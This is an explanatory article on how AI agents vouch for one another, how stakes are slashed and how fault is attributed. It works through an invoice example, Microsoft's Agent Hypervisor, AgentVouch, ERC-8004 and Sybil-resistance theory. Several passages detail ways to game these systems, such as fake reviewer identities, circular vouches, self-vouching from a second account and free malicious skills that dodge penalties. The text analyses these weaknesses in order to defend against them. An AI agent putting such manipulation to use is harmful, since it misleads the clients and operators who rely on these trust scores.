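# Trust vouching, slashing and fault attribution between AI agents

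## What vouching, slashing and fault attribution are

Vouching, slashing and fault attribution together let AI agents work with agents they have never dealt with. An established agent vouches for a newcomer and puts up something it can lose. If the newcomer misbehaves, fault attribution determines which agent was at fault, and slashing penalizes that agent and the one that vouched for it. The ideas are old, but their use between AI agents dates mostly from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is still at the design stage.

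An agent here is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that acts and exchanges messages on someone's behalf. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe its core as a loop: the model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and owns what the agent stakes. Software has no money of its own to lose, so a penalty on an agent deters only to the extent that it affects the operator.

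An agent delegates when it passes part of its task to another agent. It sends a message describing the work, perhaps with a payment, and uses the reply in its own next step. Protocols for most of this already exist. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents advertise their skills and hand over tasks, and x402 lets software pay for a service inside an ordinary web request. But these protocols don't establish whether one agent should rely on another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap.

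Delegation between strangers may still be rare. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and as of mid-2026 they found few organisations that deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools, where a lead agent gives sub-tasks to worker agents it started itself, so the agents are hardly strangers.

### Why an unknown agent is hard to assess

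*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) separates two things that a single score tends to blur: how good an agent's reviews are, and how much evidence stands behind them. A perfect score from three jobs should count for less than the same score from three hundred. A new agent has neither reviews nor evidence, and if clients choose agents by their records, it never gets the work it needs to build one.

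Even where records exist, they may not hold anyone accountable. On an open network, an operator can cheat a client, abandon the agent's identity and return under a new one. An operator can also run many accounts at once and make them look like independent agents. Using false identities this way is called a "Sybil attack", a term that goes back to a 2002 paper by John Douceur. The false identities can praise one another or all vouch for the same newcomer.

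There is evidence of this problem in practice. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, or nearly ninety agents per person, though running many agents is not in itself deceptive. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence in reviews of agents on three public blockchains. They flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers, depending on the chain, as coordinated false identities. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about five cents on the most expensive chain. They inferred which identities were false from behaviour, so the exact shares are uncertain, but even the lowest would make a simple average of reviews nearly worthless.

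Many agents run on the same underlying model, or on models with similar training, so they tend to make the same mistakes, a problem with no good human parallel. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two copies of one model presumably do so even more often. A second opinion from another agent is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and so is a good record that one copy earned on work very different from the current job.

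*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that trust in an agent must rest on cryptography because an agent cannot be shamed, jailed or meaningfully fined. The software can't be punished in these ways, but a court can fine its operator if anyone can find them. The harder cases are when nobody can find the operator, or when suing an operator in another jurisdiction would cost more than the job was worth.

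Vouching is meant to get round this. The client can check whether an agent with its own track record will risk a loss if the newcomer fails, instead of judging the newcomer directly. The voucher may have information the client lacks, either from trying the newcomer on small jobs or because its operator knows the newcomer's operator. And because the voucher puts up its stake in advance, nobody has to track down an operator afterwards to collect. All this assumes that the voucher is a separate party. If one operator controls both agents, the vouch is only a deposit and adds no independent judgement.

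### An invoice, from vouch to penalty

Suppose a client receives a supplier's invoice for $1,200 and hires agent A to pay it. A handles payments and asks agent B, a newcomer, to read the invoice. A accepts B because S, an agent with a long record, has vouched for it. B reads the amount as $12,000. A checking agent, C, approves the reading, and A sends the payment. The client has now overpaid by $10,800. Each of the four agents has a different operator.

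B may have dropped a decimal point by mistake, or its operator may be colluding with the supplier. The two look much the same from outside, and "misbehaviour" in this field usually covers both.

Before the client appears, the voucher, S, records a commitment that the vouched agent, B, can be trusted. S backs this commitment with a stake, which is money or reputation that S locks up and may lose as a penalty. Some systems call the voucher a "sponsor" and the stake a "bond" or "collateral". B may also put up a stake. If S vouches for several newcomers, an exposure cap may limit its total loss.

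A then sends B the invoice, B opens the file and replies with a figure, C approves the figure, and A orders the payment. The record of these messages and actions is called the trace. A well-instrumented system keeps the trace in a single log, but when the agents run on different companies' machines, each operator holds only part of it.

The failure happens when A pays, but the client may not notice the overpayment until it reconciles its accounts weeks later. The vouch therefore has to extend past delivery for a set period, called a challenge window, in which the client can still report the overpayment and the stake can still be taken.

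Once the client complains, someone has to identify which agent, and which of its steps, is responsible. This is called fault attribution. B got the number wrong. C was there to catch this sort of mistake and didn't. A sent ten times the right amount without comparing it with the invoice. One common rule is to assign fault for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into success. Under that rule, B is at fault. A client who had paid C to check the figure might reasonably blame C instead. S could lose its stake if B is at fault, but would lose nothing if C is.

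The last step is a slash, which takes part or all of a stake as a penalty, or a release, which lets the stake be used again. If B is at fault, B loses its own stake, if it has one, and S loses some of what it put behind B. Making S pay for B's misbehaviour is a form of joint liability. If other agents have vouched for S, the penalty may also reach them, which is called a slash cascade. Depending on the rules, the forfeited money may go to the client, to whoever reported the fault, or to nobody, so the client may not recover its loss. If the challenge window closes without a complaint, or the fault turns out to lie with C or A alone, the vouch ends and S's stake is released.

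### Where the ideas come from

The oldest precedent is the guarantor, who promises to repay a lender if the borrower does not, so the lender can rely on the guarantor without knowing the borrower. Roman law had detailed rules for such promises. Group lending spreads the same burden among the borrowers. Grameen Bank, which grew out of Muhammad Yunus's lending experiments in Bangladesh in the 1970s, lent without collateral to villagers in groups of five. If one member defaulted, the others could lose access to further loans. Neighbours were expected to know who was reliable and to put pressure on one another, though economists still disagree about how much joint liability explains the high repayment rates. Builders of agent systems have also borrowed from other parts of finance. Fortune (2026) describes an open-source Agentic Risk Standard that is meant to do for agents what escrow, insurance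 and clearing houses do for ordinary transactions.

The idea of vouching along a chain comes from cryptography. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991. Its users had no central authority to confirm that a stranger's encryption key belonged to the person named on it, so they signed the keys of people they had met. The program accepted a stranger's key if it carried enough signatures from people the user had marked as reliable introducers. In this system, called the "web of trust", a signature vouched for someone's identity, not their future behavior, and signers faced no penalty for carelessness.

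Slashing comes from proof-of-stake blockchains, in which participants lock up coins for the right to help decide which transactions enter a shared ledger. Early designs let a participant back two conflicting versions of the ledger at no cost. In January 2014 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed a scheme called Slasher that would penalize anyone caught signing both versions. Ethereum has used slashing since its proof-of-stake chain started in December 2020.

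Slashing works well there largely because two contradictory messages with the same signature prove the offence, and any computer can check them. In the invoice example, B's signature can prove that B sent the figure $12,000, but someone still has to look at the invoice to see that the figure is wrong, and then decide how to divide the blame between B, C and A. This makes slashing harder to carry over than anything else agent systems have borrowed.

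### Platforms and open networks

Developers are now using these ideas in two quite different settings. One is a platform, where a single organisation runs the place where the agents meet, sets the rules and carries out the penalties. Reid and colleagues further distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, as in a marketplace. A platform can be either. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, a platform program in public preview, lets a high-trust agent sponsor a low-trust one, and both take a penalty after a violation.

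A platform can keep the whole trace in one place and tie each agent to a known operator. The stake can be a trust score instead of money, because the score has value as long as the platform decides what a high score gives access to. The drawback is that every participant depends on the platform's judgement. The case for slashing also changes when one company owns all the agents, because fining S would only move money within the company. Lowering S's score and cutting B's permissions can still limit the damage, but this is closer to containment than to deterrence.

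An open network has no central authority to admit or expel agents. The best-known attempt to build trust there is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an Ethereum standard with public registries for agents' identities, reviews of the agents and independent checks of their work. Gatta and colleagues point out that such an identity persists on the blockchain without being tied to any accountable person. Trust therefore has to depend much more on the stake, which is typically cryptocurrency in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules. The contract can take S's money without S's consent, but it cannot judge who misread an invoice, so its rules have to specify in advance who will decide.

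The client with the $10,800 shortfall can pursue its complaint much more easily on a platform than on an open network. On a platform, it can complain to the organisation in charge, whose staff can open the log, find B's misreading, and demote B and penalise S the same day. On an open network, it has to file a claim before the challenge window closes, gather evidence from operators who may not want to share it, and then persuade whoever the contract names as judge. S, whose own money is at stake, has a strong incentive to argue that C was at fault.

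## What one agent commits to when it vouches for another

Whether S loses anything over the misread invoice depends on what S promised. A bare statement that S trusts B would commit S to nothing. A vouch with consequences looks more like a short contract, for example:

> S vouches for B's reading of supplier invoices, on jobs that B accepts before 31 December. S stakes $2,000 and forfeits it if B reports a wrong amount and the client files a claim within thirty days of delivery.

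This names a voucher, a vouched agent, the tasks, the period, the stake and the event that triggers the loss.

The names have to point to something the client can check, usually a cryptographic key or a blockchain account. A key shows that the same party still controls the account, but not which program is running behind it or whether that party controls other accounts.

The tasks matter because S has seen B do only certain kinds of work. If S tried B on invoices and the vouch names no task, S could lose its stake when B books the wrong flight. The end date keeps S from being liable for B forever, and the thirty days are the challenge window. The client also needs to know how much S has staked on other agents, because $2,000 that already backs five newcomers protects the client less than $2,000 that backs one.

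The trigger, the condition under which S loses the stake it put up for B, is the hardest part to write. If the trigger is that B reports the wrong amount, anyone with the invoice can check it. But if B gets the amount right and the supplier's bank account wrong, the client loses the whole payment and S keeps its stake. A broader trigger, such as "misbehaviour", would cover the bank account error, but S and the client would then have to argue about what counts as misbehaviour.

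### Ratings, credentials, permissions and insurance

Several other arrangements are also called trust and are easy to mistake for a vouch. IETF's *PACT* (2026), an early draft for contracts between agents, separates them. It requires the contract that both sides sign to include liability, and leaves identity, delegation of authority and reputation to other systems.

A rating describes past work. If S hires B in March and leaves a five-star review, and B then misreads the client's invoice in June, the review is still an honest account of March, and S owes nothing. Reviews under ERC-8004 are ratings in this sense, and so are the automatic scores in Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for AgentMesh, the companion package to Agent Hypervisor. AgentMesh scores each agent from 0 to 1,000. Policy compliance and security each count for 25% of the score, output quality for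 20%, and efficient use of resources and smooth dealings with other agents for 15% each. An agent starts at 500, and by default the system revokes it if its score falls below 300. When B fails, B's score drops, but the agents that accepted its earlier work lose nothing.

A client can use an identity credential to check who B is. Microsoft lets an operator attach a human "sponsor", such as alice@company.com, to an agent's AgentMesh identity. Alice is someone to hold accountable, but the identity record contains no stake that she would lose. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) proposes a standard for deeper checks of an agent's code, web application and wallet. B could pass all of these checks, with Alice as its sponsor, and still misread $1,200 as $12,000.

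Delegation of authority sets what an agent may do. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8196*, an agent's wallet makes a payment only with cryptographic proof that the payment complies with a policy set by the money's owner. If the client had forbidden payments above $5,000, the wallet would have blocked the $12,000 payment, which no vouch could have done. But the same policy would let A pay $4,000 on a $1,200 invoice, and it gives the client no claim on anyone for the $2,800 overpaid.

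Insurance is the closest thing to a vouch, since in both cases someone else bears the loss. But an ordinary liability policy usually excludes fraud by the insured. If B's operator had colluded with the supplier, B's insurer would probably refuse to pay. S's vouch would still apply, because a wrong amount triggers it whatever the motive.

Insurers also rely on claims being mostly independent. tianpan.co's *Nobody will underwrite your agent* (2026) argues that agents break this assumption, because one bad model update can make every copy fail in the same way at once. A voucher that backs twenty agents on the same model therefore risks having to cover all of them at once, probably without an insurer's reserves. A voucher that backs only one newcomer avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on spreading risk.

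### Lending a trust score in Agent Hypervisor

In Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor, one agent's vouch gives another more access. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1, which determines its privilege level, or "ring". An agent at 0.60 or below stays in a sandbox. Above 0.60, it may take reversible actions. Irreversible actions require a score above 0.95 and consensus. The top ring, which controls the hypervisor itself, requires a human engineer's approval whatever the agent's score.

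Microsoft illustrates sponsorship with a sponsor scored at 0.92 and a newcomer at 0.45. On its own, the newcomer would stay in the sandbox, where it has no network or file access and can run two tools at once under the default settings in Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026). Its score is also below the 0.50 that the draft requires for a temporary promotion. With the sponsor's support, the newcomer enters the standard ring, where it can reach approved network addresses, use some files and run eight tools.

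The description that Microsoft published with version 2.0.0 of the package contains a formula for this:

effective score = newcomer's own score + ω × bonded part of the sponsor's score

It gives no value or definition for ω, the weight that determines how much of the sponsor's standing carries over, so the formula alone isn't enough to calculate the newcomer's exact score. The table shows how different weights would affect the 0.92 and 0.45 example, assuming the bonded part is a share of the sponsor's score.

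| Share of its score the sponsor bonds | Bonded score | Newcomer's score if ω = 0.25 | If ω = 0.5 | If ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.092 | 0.473 | 0.496 | 0.542 |
| 20% | 0.184 | 0.496 | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| 50% | 0.460 | 0.565 | 0.680 | 0.910 |
| 80% | 0.736 | 0.634 | 0.818 | 1.186 |

The newcomer needs another 0.15 to reach the threshold. At a weight of 0.5, the sponsor would have to bond just over 0.30, about a third of its score. The last figure in the table is above the scale's maximum of 1, so either ω stays below about 0.75 or the software caps the result at 1. Even at a weight of 0.7, a sponsor that bonded 80% of its score would lift the newcomer to 0.965, above the sponsor's own 0.92 and high enough for irreversible actions if consensus followed. Delegation in the same system can't lift an agent above its sponsor, because the draft specification forbids an agent from passing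 a subordinate more privilege than it has.

The formula may no longer apply. Microsoft's description of version 2.0.2 replaces it with the example of the 0.92 sponsor. The draft specification of May 2026 describes the effective score as raw reputation combined with "environmental factors" and does not mention vouching. It assigns each action a risk weight, by default 0.2 if the action is fully reversible and 0.95 if it is irreversible, but doesn't connect these weights with ω. If ω were the risk weight, a vouch would raise a newcomer's score most for the actions that are hardest to undo, which seems backwards.

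The exposure cap has also changed since version 2.0.0, when a sponsor could by default bond at most 80% of its score, so a sponsor at 0.92 could bond up to 0.736. In the current documentation, the cap is an optional setting that limits a voucher's total liability, and its default is "None". Taken literally, this means a voucher's liability has no limit unless the operator sets one, though the code may still fall back on a built-in figure.

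The rings don't fit the invoice example well, because they control what an agent can do directly, and B caused the loss through a number that A believed. The draft specification classes any read-only action as safe for the sandbox. If A pastes the invoice into its message, B only has to read it and reply with a number, so B needs no sponsor for the step that causes the loss. By default B would need 0.60 to join the session, but an operator can lower that.

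The trigger for slashing has a similar gap. A sponsor loses its stake when the agent it sponsored "violates intent", and Microsoft's description of version 2.0.0 includes two ways this can happen. The agent's output can fail a check against its declared capabilities, or a multi-step job can fail and leave completed steps that the system can't undo. As described, neither would obviously catch the mistake here, because B returned a dollar amount, as an invoice reader should, and A's payment went through without an error.

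### Staking money on AgentVouch

AgentVouch is a marketplace for "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that agents install to do a new kind of task. A malicious skill can steal passwords or open a back door, so an agent has good reason to ask who wrote it. AgentVouch's *How to verify an AI agent before giving it access or payment* recommends checking the author's registration, the stake behind the author and any disputes, rather than relying on a name or badge.

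Anyone who vouches for an author on AgentVouch stakes USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. An earlier version used SOL, the Solana blockchain's own coin, whose price moves, so the backing behind an author could shrink without anyone withdrawing it. AgentVouch promises in *On-Chain Reputation Oracle for AI Agents* that vouchers "lose real money" if an agent turns malicious. But its setup instructions direct users to Solana's devnet, a test network whose tokens have no market value. For now, a careless vouch there costs the voucher nothing of value, and the design remains untested with real money at stake.

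The vouch covers the author, so a voucher who has read one skill carefully is also backing the author's other skills and anything the author adds later. Authors can also post their own bond. In AgentVouch's sample record, one voucher has staked 500 USDC and the author has posted 250.

When a buyer opens a dispute over a skill, the system records everyone backing the author at that moment. If the author sold the skill and the dispute succeeds, the penalty comes first from the author's bond, and the vouchers cover what remains. A penalty of 400 USDC would take 250 from the author and 150 from the voucher. If the skill was free, the penalty is limited to the author's bond and the voucher loses nothing.

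That exception matters because an attacker who wants to spread a malicious skill would presumably give it away, and vouchers have nothing at risk when a skill is free. The sample record still shows 750 USDC as the total stake behind the author. AgentVouch warns that not every dispute can draw on this total, but a program that reads only the total could easily miss the warning.

Vouchers also receive part of the income from paid skills. This pays them for tying up their money and perhaps for examining an author's work. It also gives them a reason to back authors who sell well, whether or not those authors are careful.

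### Reputation and money as stakes

A money stake has a clear cost. S can't use the $2,000 while the vouch lasts, and it knows the most it can lose. The harm from losing reputation depends on what the score let the sponsor do. Suppose a slash subtracts the bonded score. A sponsor at 0.92 that loses 0.30 drops to 0.62 and stays in the standard ring, whereas one that loses 0.33 drops to 0.59 and is moved to the sandbox. The second penalty is only slightly larger but does far more harm. Neither penalty matters much to an operator that is about to leave the platform.

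Reputation can also recover. In AgentMesh's scoring, each new result moves the relevant measure a tenth of the way towards that result's value, so seven good results in a row repair about half the damage from a bad one. One failure in output quality would lower the score of an agent with a perfect record by about 20 points out of 1,000, however much money the client lost.

Staking money favours richer agents, so a careless agent with a rich operator can vouch for more than a careful one with a small budget. A trust score, by contrast, has to come from past conduct, provided nobody has faked it. Xiong and colleagues found that fabricating a reputation could cost about five cents, which suggests that this advantage depends heavily on preventing fakes, at least on open networks.

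For the client, the bigger difference is compensation. If S loses 0.30 of its trust score, the client is still short $10,800. S's $2,000 could repay nearly a fifth of that, if the rules send it to the client. Compensation may be small under AgentVouch's rules. After a successful dispute over a paid skill, whoever is authorised to resolve it can fund a refund pool, but no buyer can claim more than the purchase price. An agent that paid one dollar for a skill that stole its operator's passwords could recover at most one dollar. The author's sales income can help fund refunds, but by default the author can withdraw it immediately, so it may be gone before anyone complains.

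S could pledge the same reputation to any number of newcomers unless the system keeps track of what S has already pledged. Agent Hypervisor's original 80% cap would prevent this if it counts all of a sponsor's vouches together. A sponsor at 0.92 could then back two newcomers at 0.30 each, but not three. Locking up money makes double pledging harder, but one stake can still cover many users. AgentVouch's sample skill has 42 installations, so 750 USDC comes to less than $18 per installation, before counting anyone who installed the author's other skills.

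### Where the definition comes under strain

#### Two agents that vouch for each other

Mutual vouches can be sound when they are backed by money. If X and Y have different operators and each stakes $500 on the other, each has a reason to check the other's work. But if they are colluding, the stakes serve only as deposits and don't show that either agent checked the other.

When agents stake reputation, two that vouch for each other may both gain standing they haven't earned. For example, two agents with scores of 0.45 would both start in Agent Hypervisor's sandbox. Under the 2.0.0 formula with a weight of 0.5, each could bond 80% of its score, or 0.36, and raise the other to 0.63, which would put both in the standard ring. Banning circular vouches or setting a minimum score for sponsors would stop this. A more general fix is to deduct whatever a sponsor lends from its own usable score, so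 that vouching transfers standing without adding to the total.

#### A voucher and a vouched agent with the same operator

This is relatively easy to spot on a platform. The AgentMesh registry records an organisation and a human sponsor's email address for each agent, so the platform could refuse vouches between agents that share them. On a blockchain, the two agents may appear only as unrelated accounts.

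On AgentVouch, an operator could use a second account to stake money behind its own skills. If the skills are for sale, the operator would also collect the voucher's share of the income. If they are free, the stake is safe from any dispute about them. AgentVouch treats a reputation score above 100 million as a sign of a well-established author, and in its sample record the score is almost exactly the amount staked in millionths of a dollar. If that holds generally, staking about 100 USDC from a second account would be enough to look well established. AgentVouch requires no author bond for free skills that stay off the blockchain, so the operator could publish a malicious one and risk only the account's reputation.

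#### A vouch for competence read as a vouch for honesty

S may have tested B on fifty old invoices and found every figure correct. This is good evidence that B can read invoices, but weak evidence about what B's operator would do if a supplier offered it a share of an overpayment, because the operator had nothing to gain from any of the test invoices.

Trust scores tend to blur the difference between doing good work and following the rules. When an agent completes a task in AgentMesh, the system raises its scores for both output quality and policy compliance, but when the agent fails, only the quality score falls. Microsoft explains that an agent can fail while following every rule. But an agent can also succeed while breaking rules, so a long run of correct answers will make B look more rule-abiding even if nobody has checked whether it followed them.

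The client can also be hurt if a vouch is read as covering only bad intent. AgentVouch presents its stakes as protection against agents that turn malicious, and Agent Hypervisor penalises violations of intent. If B accidentally dropped a decimal point, S could argue that the vouch never covered carelessness. The sample vouch between S and B avoids this argument because it depends on whether the amount was wrong, regardless of B's motives.

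#### An agent that changes model after the vouch

Suppose B's operator moves B to a cheaper model a month after S vouched. B keeps its key, name and trust score, and the vouch still refers to "B". But S tested the old model, and the new one may read decimal points differently.

S can fairly object that it never agreed to vouch for this agent. The client can answer that it could not see the change and that S was better placed to ask B's operator about it. S could settle this in advance by naming the model version in the vouch and having the vouch lapse if the version changes. That works only if the operator reports the change, and the model's provider may alter the model without telling the operator.

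Existing safeguards don't detect when an agent changes its model. AgentVouch gives each multi-file skill a fingerprint that changes whenever one of its files does, but the fingerprint doesn't cover the model an agent uses to run the skill. AgentMesh lowers an agent's score over time if the agent earns no positive results. This catches inactive agents, but an agent that stays active after changing models keeps its score.

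A change of model can also affect several vouches at once. If a sponsor at 0.92 has bonded 0.30 for each of two newcomers that run on the same model, one bad update could make both fail on the same day. The sponsor would drop to 0.32 and end up in the sandbox itself, even though it never exceeded the 80% cap.

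## How far trust carries along a chain of vouches

When A gave B the invoice to read, it knew S from S's long record but knew nothing about B. A treated trust as transitive, trusting B because it trusted S and S trusted B. People reason this way all the time and it often works, but it depends on more than the two facts A can see.

### The argument from S to B

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

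1. A has good reason to trust S.
2. S vouches for B.
3. An agent that deserves trust for its own work is also a competent and honest judge of other agents.
4. S's vouch covers the kind of job A wants done.
5. So A has good reason to trust B.

A can check the first two premises against S's record and the recorded vouch. The third is weak because S may have earned its record by reading invoices, which is little evidence that S can test another agent and no evidence that S would be honest about an agent whose operator it does business with. PGP had users mark reliable introducers separately for this reason.

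*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) builds the same separation into its simulations of Cairn, a service on which agents rate the tools and other agents they use. One type of simulated agent always answers wrongly but rates its peers truthfully. Another, the colluder, answers correctly only inside its own group, and gives the group top ratings and everyone else zero. An agent that had seen a colluder's work only from inside the group would think the colluder an excellent voucher.

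The fourth premise fails when a vouch for reading invoices gets B a job reading contracts. A longer chain makes this more likely, because each voucher may have tested the next agent on something slightly different.

A longer chain is also weaker simply because it has more vouchers who might be poor judges. Suppose each voucher has an 80% chance of being a reliable judge, independently of the others. If all of them are reliable, the agent at the end is sound; otherwise, A knows no more about that agent than about a random stranger. If half of all strangers are sound, A can be 90% confident that the agent is sound with one voucher, 82% with two and 66% with five. If only one stranger in ten is sound, those figures fall to 82%, 68% and 39%.

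These figures apply when bad vouches are accidental. An attacker will look for the most careless voucher on the network, and needs only one to reach everyone who trusts that voucher, directly or through others.

Several vouches for B are better evidence than one only if the agents who gave them judged B independently. If two of those agents rely on the same test of B, or run on the same model, A is counting one opinion twice.

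### Averaging everyone's ratings

The simplest way to combine many opinions is to average the ratings from everyone who claims to have dealt with B, ignoring chains of vouches. If ten honest clients rate B 20 out of 100 on average, and B's operator then creates a thousand false identities that each rate B 100, the average rises to 99.

Xiong and colleagues measured how far this has gone under ERC-8004. They collected every identity and review record on Ethereum from 29 January to 13 May 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base from 3 February to the same end date. They left out the standard's registry for independent checks because they found no live deployment of it.

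| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of scored reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouping reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. A company that opens accounts for its customers could produce the same pattern, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. On BNB Smart Chain, 59.2% is only about 45 accounts, but they wrote nearly all the reviews.

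The false reviews can raise or lower an agent's score. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

One top rating is usually enough to change how an agent looks. Looking only at ratings that appear to use a scale from 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed a single extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The number of top ratings an attacker needs is

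k = n × (target − current average) ÷ (100 − target), rounded up,

where n is the number of ratings the agent already has. An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs one more to reach 90. An agent with a hundred ratings averaging 85 needs fifty, which at Base's median fee would still cost only about 14 cents.

The registry doesn't enforce the rating scale, so a single extreme score can distort an agent's average even more. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one more review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

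Allowing only paying clients to leave reviews would make this harder. At least 98.7% of the reviews on each chain now come with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent anyone a payment of the kind agents there normally use.

ERC-8004 warns against averaging everyone's reviews and expects each client to choose which reviewers to count. But the client still has to work out which reviewers to trust, which was the original problem.

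### More cautious averages

Cairn averages ratings more carefully. It starts each agent with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, halves the weight of past ratings every three days, and pulls the result towards the middle when there is little evidence:

score = c × average + (1 − c) × ½, where c = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the total weight of recent ratings, k is a constant (normally 3), and c is the system's confidence in the average. An unrated agent gets a score of 0.5 with zero confidence. One rating of zero lowers the score only to 0.458.

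Chard and colleagues ran simulations with a k of 5 and averaged the results over 100 runs. The scores of unreliable but truthful agents ended up within 0.017 of their real success rates on average. They then added slanderers, which gave every peer zero. The system wrongly condemned almost no honest agents while slanderers were a minority, but it condemned nearly all honest agents as the slanderers' share approached half. Similarly, it caught colluding groups only while they were a minority.

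It is reasonable to assume that most raters are honest when each is a separate party, but not when one operator can create raters at will. Under Cairn's formula, full marks from twenty new accounts would raise an unrated agent's score from 0.5 to about 0.90. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, so its protection depends on how hard it is to get twenty keys. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that false identities remain a fundamental threat.

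### EigenTrust

If false raters can outnumber honest ones, one remedy is to weight each rating by the rater's reputation. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) did this for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files.

Each participant i first scores every participant j it has downloaded from, by subtracting bad downloads from good ones. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total. The result, c<sub>ij</sub>, is the share of i's trust that goes to j, and each participant's shares add up to one. The algorithm then computes everyone's overall trust t from everyone else's:

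t<sub>j</sub> = (1 − a) × Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> t<sub>i</sub> + a × p<sub>j</sub>

So j's standing is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's standing. The last term returns a fixed fraction a of all trust to a few participants that the network's founders already trust, and p<sub>j</sub> is j's portion of it. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

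Suppose S is the only pre-trusted agent and a is 0.2. S gives 60% of its trust to A and 40% to B, and A and B each give all their trust to S. B then creates a false identity, F, and B and F give all their trust to each other.

| Agent | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.556 | 0.325 |
| A | 0.267 | 0.156 |
| B | 0.178 | 0.289 |
| F | – | 0.231 |

B now outranks A, and B and F together hold more than half the trust in the network, though no honest agent has changed its vouches. Trust that S passes to B used to return straight to S, but now it circulates between B and F. They would absorb all the trust in the network if a fifth of what they hold did not return to S at each step. Replacing F with a thousand false identities would leave B's score the same, because the loop causes the damage regardless of how many accounts are in it.

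*Web3Recommend* (2023), a proposal for decentralised recommendations, makes the same criticism that EigenTrust's transitive trust doesn't resist false identities. Dividing by the total also makes an agent pass on all of its trust even if it has barely dealt with anyone, so S can't say that it trusts B only a little unless it trusts someone else more.

### Limiting trust by capacity

Raph Levien started Advogato, a community site for free-software developers, in 1999. Members certified one another's skill, and the site decided which members to accept by sending a limited quantity of trust outwards from a few known accounts. The further an account was from these, the less trust it could pass on. An attacker could create thousands of accounts that certified one another, but the number accepted depended on how much trust could reach them through honest members who had wrongly certified them.

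*Trust Is Risk* (Thyfronitis Litos and Zindros, 2017) expresses the limit in money. Users keep their bitcoins in accounts shared with people they trust, and either holder can spend the money. If the client puts 100 into an account with S, then S could take it at any time, so the client's trust in S is worth 100. Chains of these accounts determine how much a user trusts a stranger.

The standard way to calculate how much trust reaches a stranger through such limits is maximum flow, the largest amount that can pass from the client to the stranger without any link carrying more than its limit. By a basic theorem about networks, the maximum flow equals the smallest total limit of any set of links whose removal would leave no path from the client to the stranger.

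If the client extends 100 to S, and S extends 40 to B, the maximum flow from the client to B is 40, the smaller of the two. The thousand false identities that raised B's average rating from 20 to 99 can't raise this limit. Even if they sit behind B and extend a million to one another, everything that reaches them still has to cross the link from S to B, so the client can lose at most 40 to B and its false identities together.

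The limit rises only when another honest agent makes a mistake. If the client also extends 30 to an agent T, and T extends 50 to one of the false identities, the client can now lose 70 to the group.

Each payment has to use up capacity along its path, at least until the client confirms that the work was good. Otherwise, a thousand payments of 40 would each pass a check of the maximum flow before payment, because the maximum flow is 40 for each of the thousand identities separately.

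The limit also covers only money that travels along the path. B might charge two dollars to read the invoice, far below the limit of 40, and the client would still lose $10,800 if A acted on the wrong figure. Capping that loss would require applying the same test to the supplier who receives the payment.

### Which reputation scores can resist false identities

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines which ways of calculating reputation can withstand false identities. It represents the network as a fixed graph in which each link has a trust value. A reputation function is "sybilproof" if no agent can get a higher score, for itself or for one of its false identities, by creating identities and arranging the links among them.

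They proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the agents' labels. In the proof, B's operator builds a complete copy of the network out of false identities. One of them occupies the same position in the copy as the most trusted agent does in the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score.

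Scores calculated from one agent's point of view can escape this result, because the calculation starts from the client and a copied network has no links from the client. Cheng and Friedman showed that such scores can be sybilproof if trust never grows as a path gets longer and if an agent gains nothing by splitting one path into several. Maximum flow meets both conditions. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalisation a necessary condition for a sybilproof system.

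This counts against a single public trust score for B. Two clients that know different agents should get different answers about B, which a single score can't provide. Choosing trusted starting points for the whole network avoids the symmetry problem but doesn't guarantee resistance to false identities. EigenTrust has such starting points, and one false identity was still enough to raise B's score.

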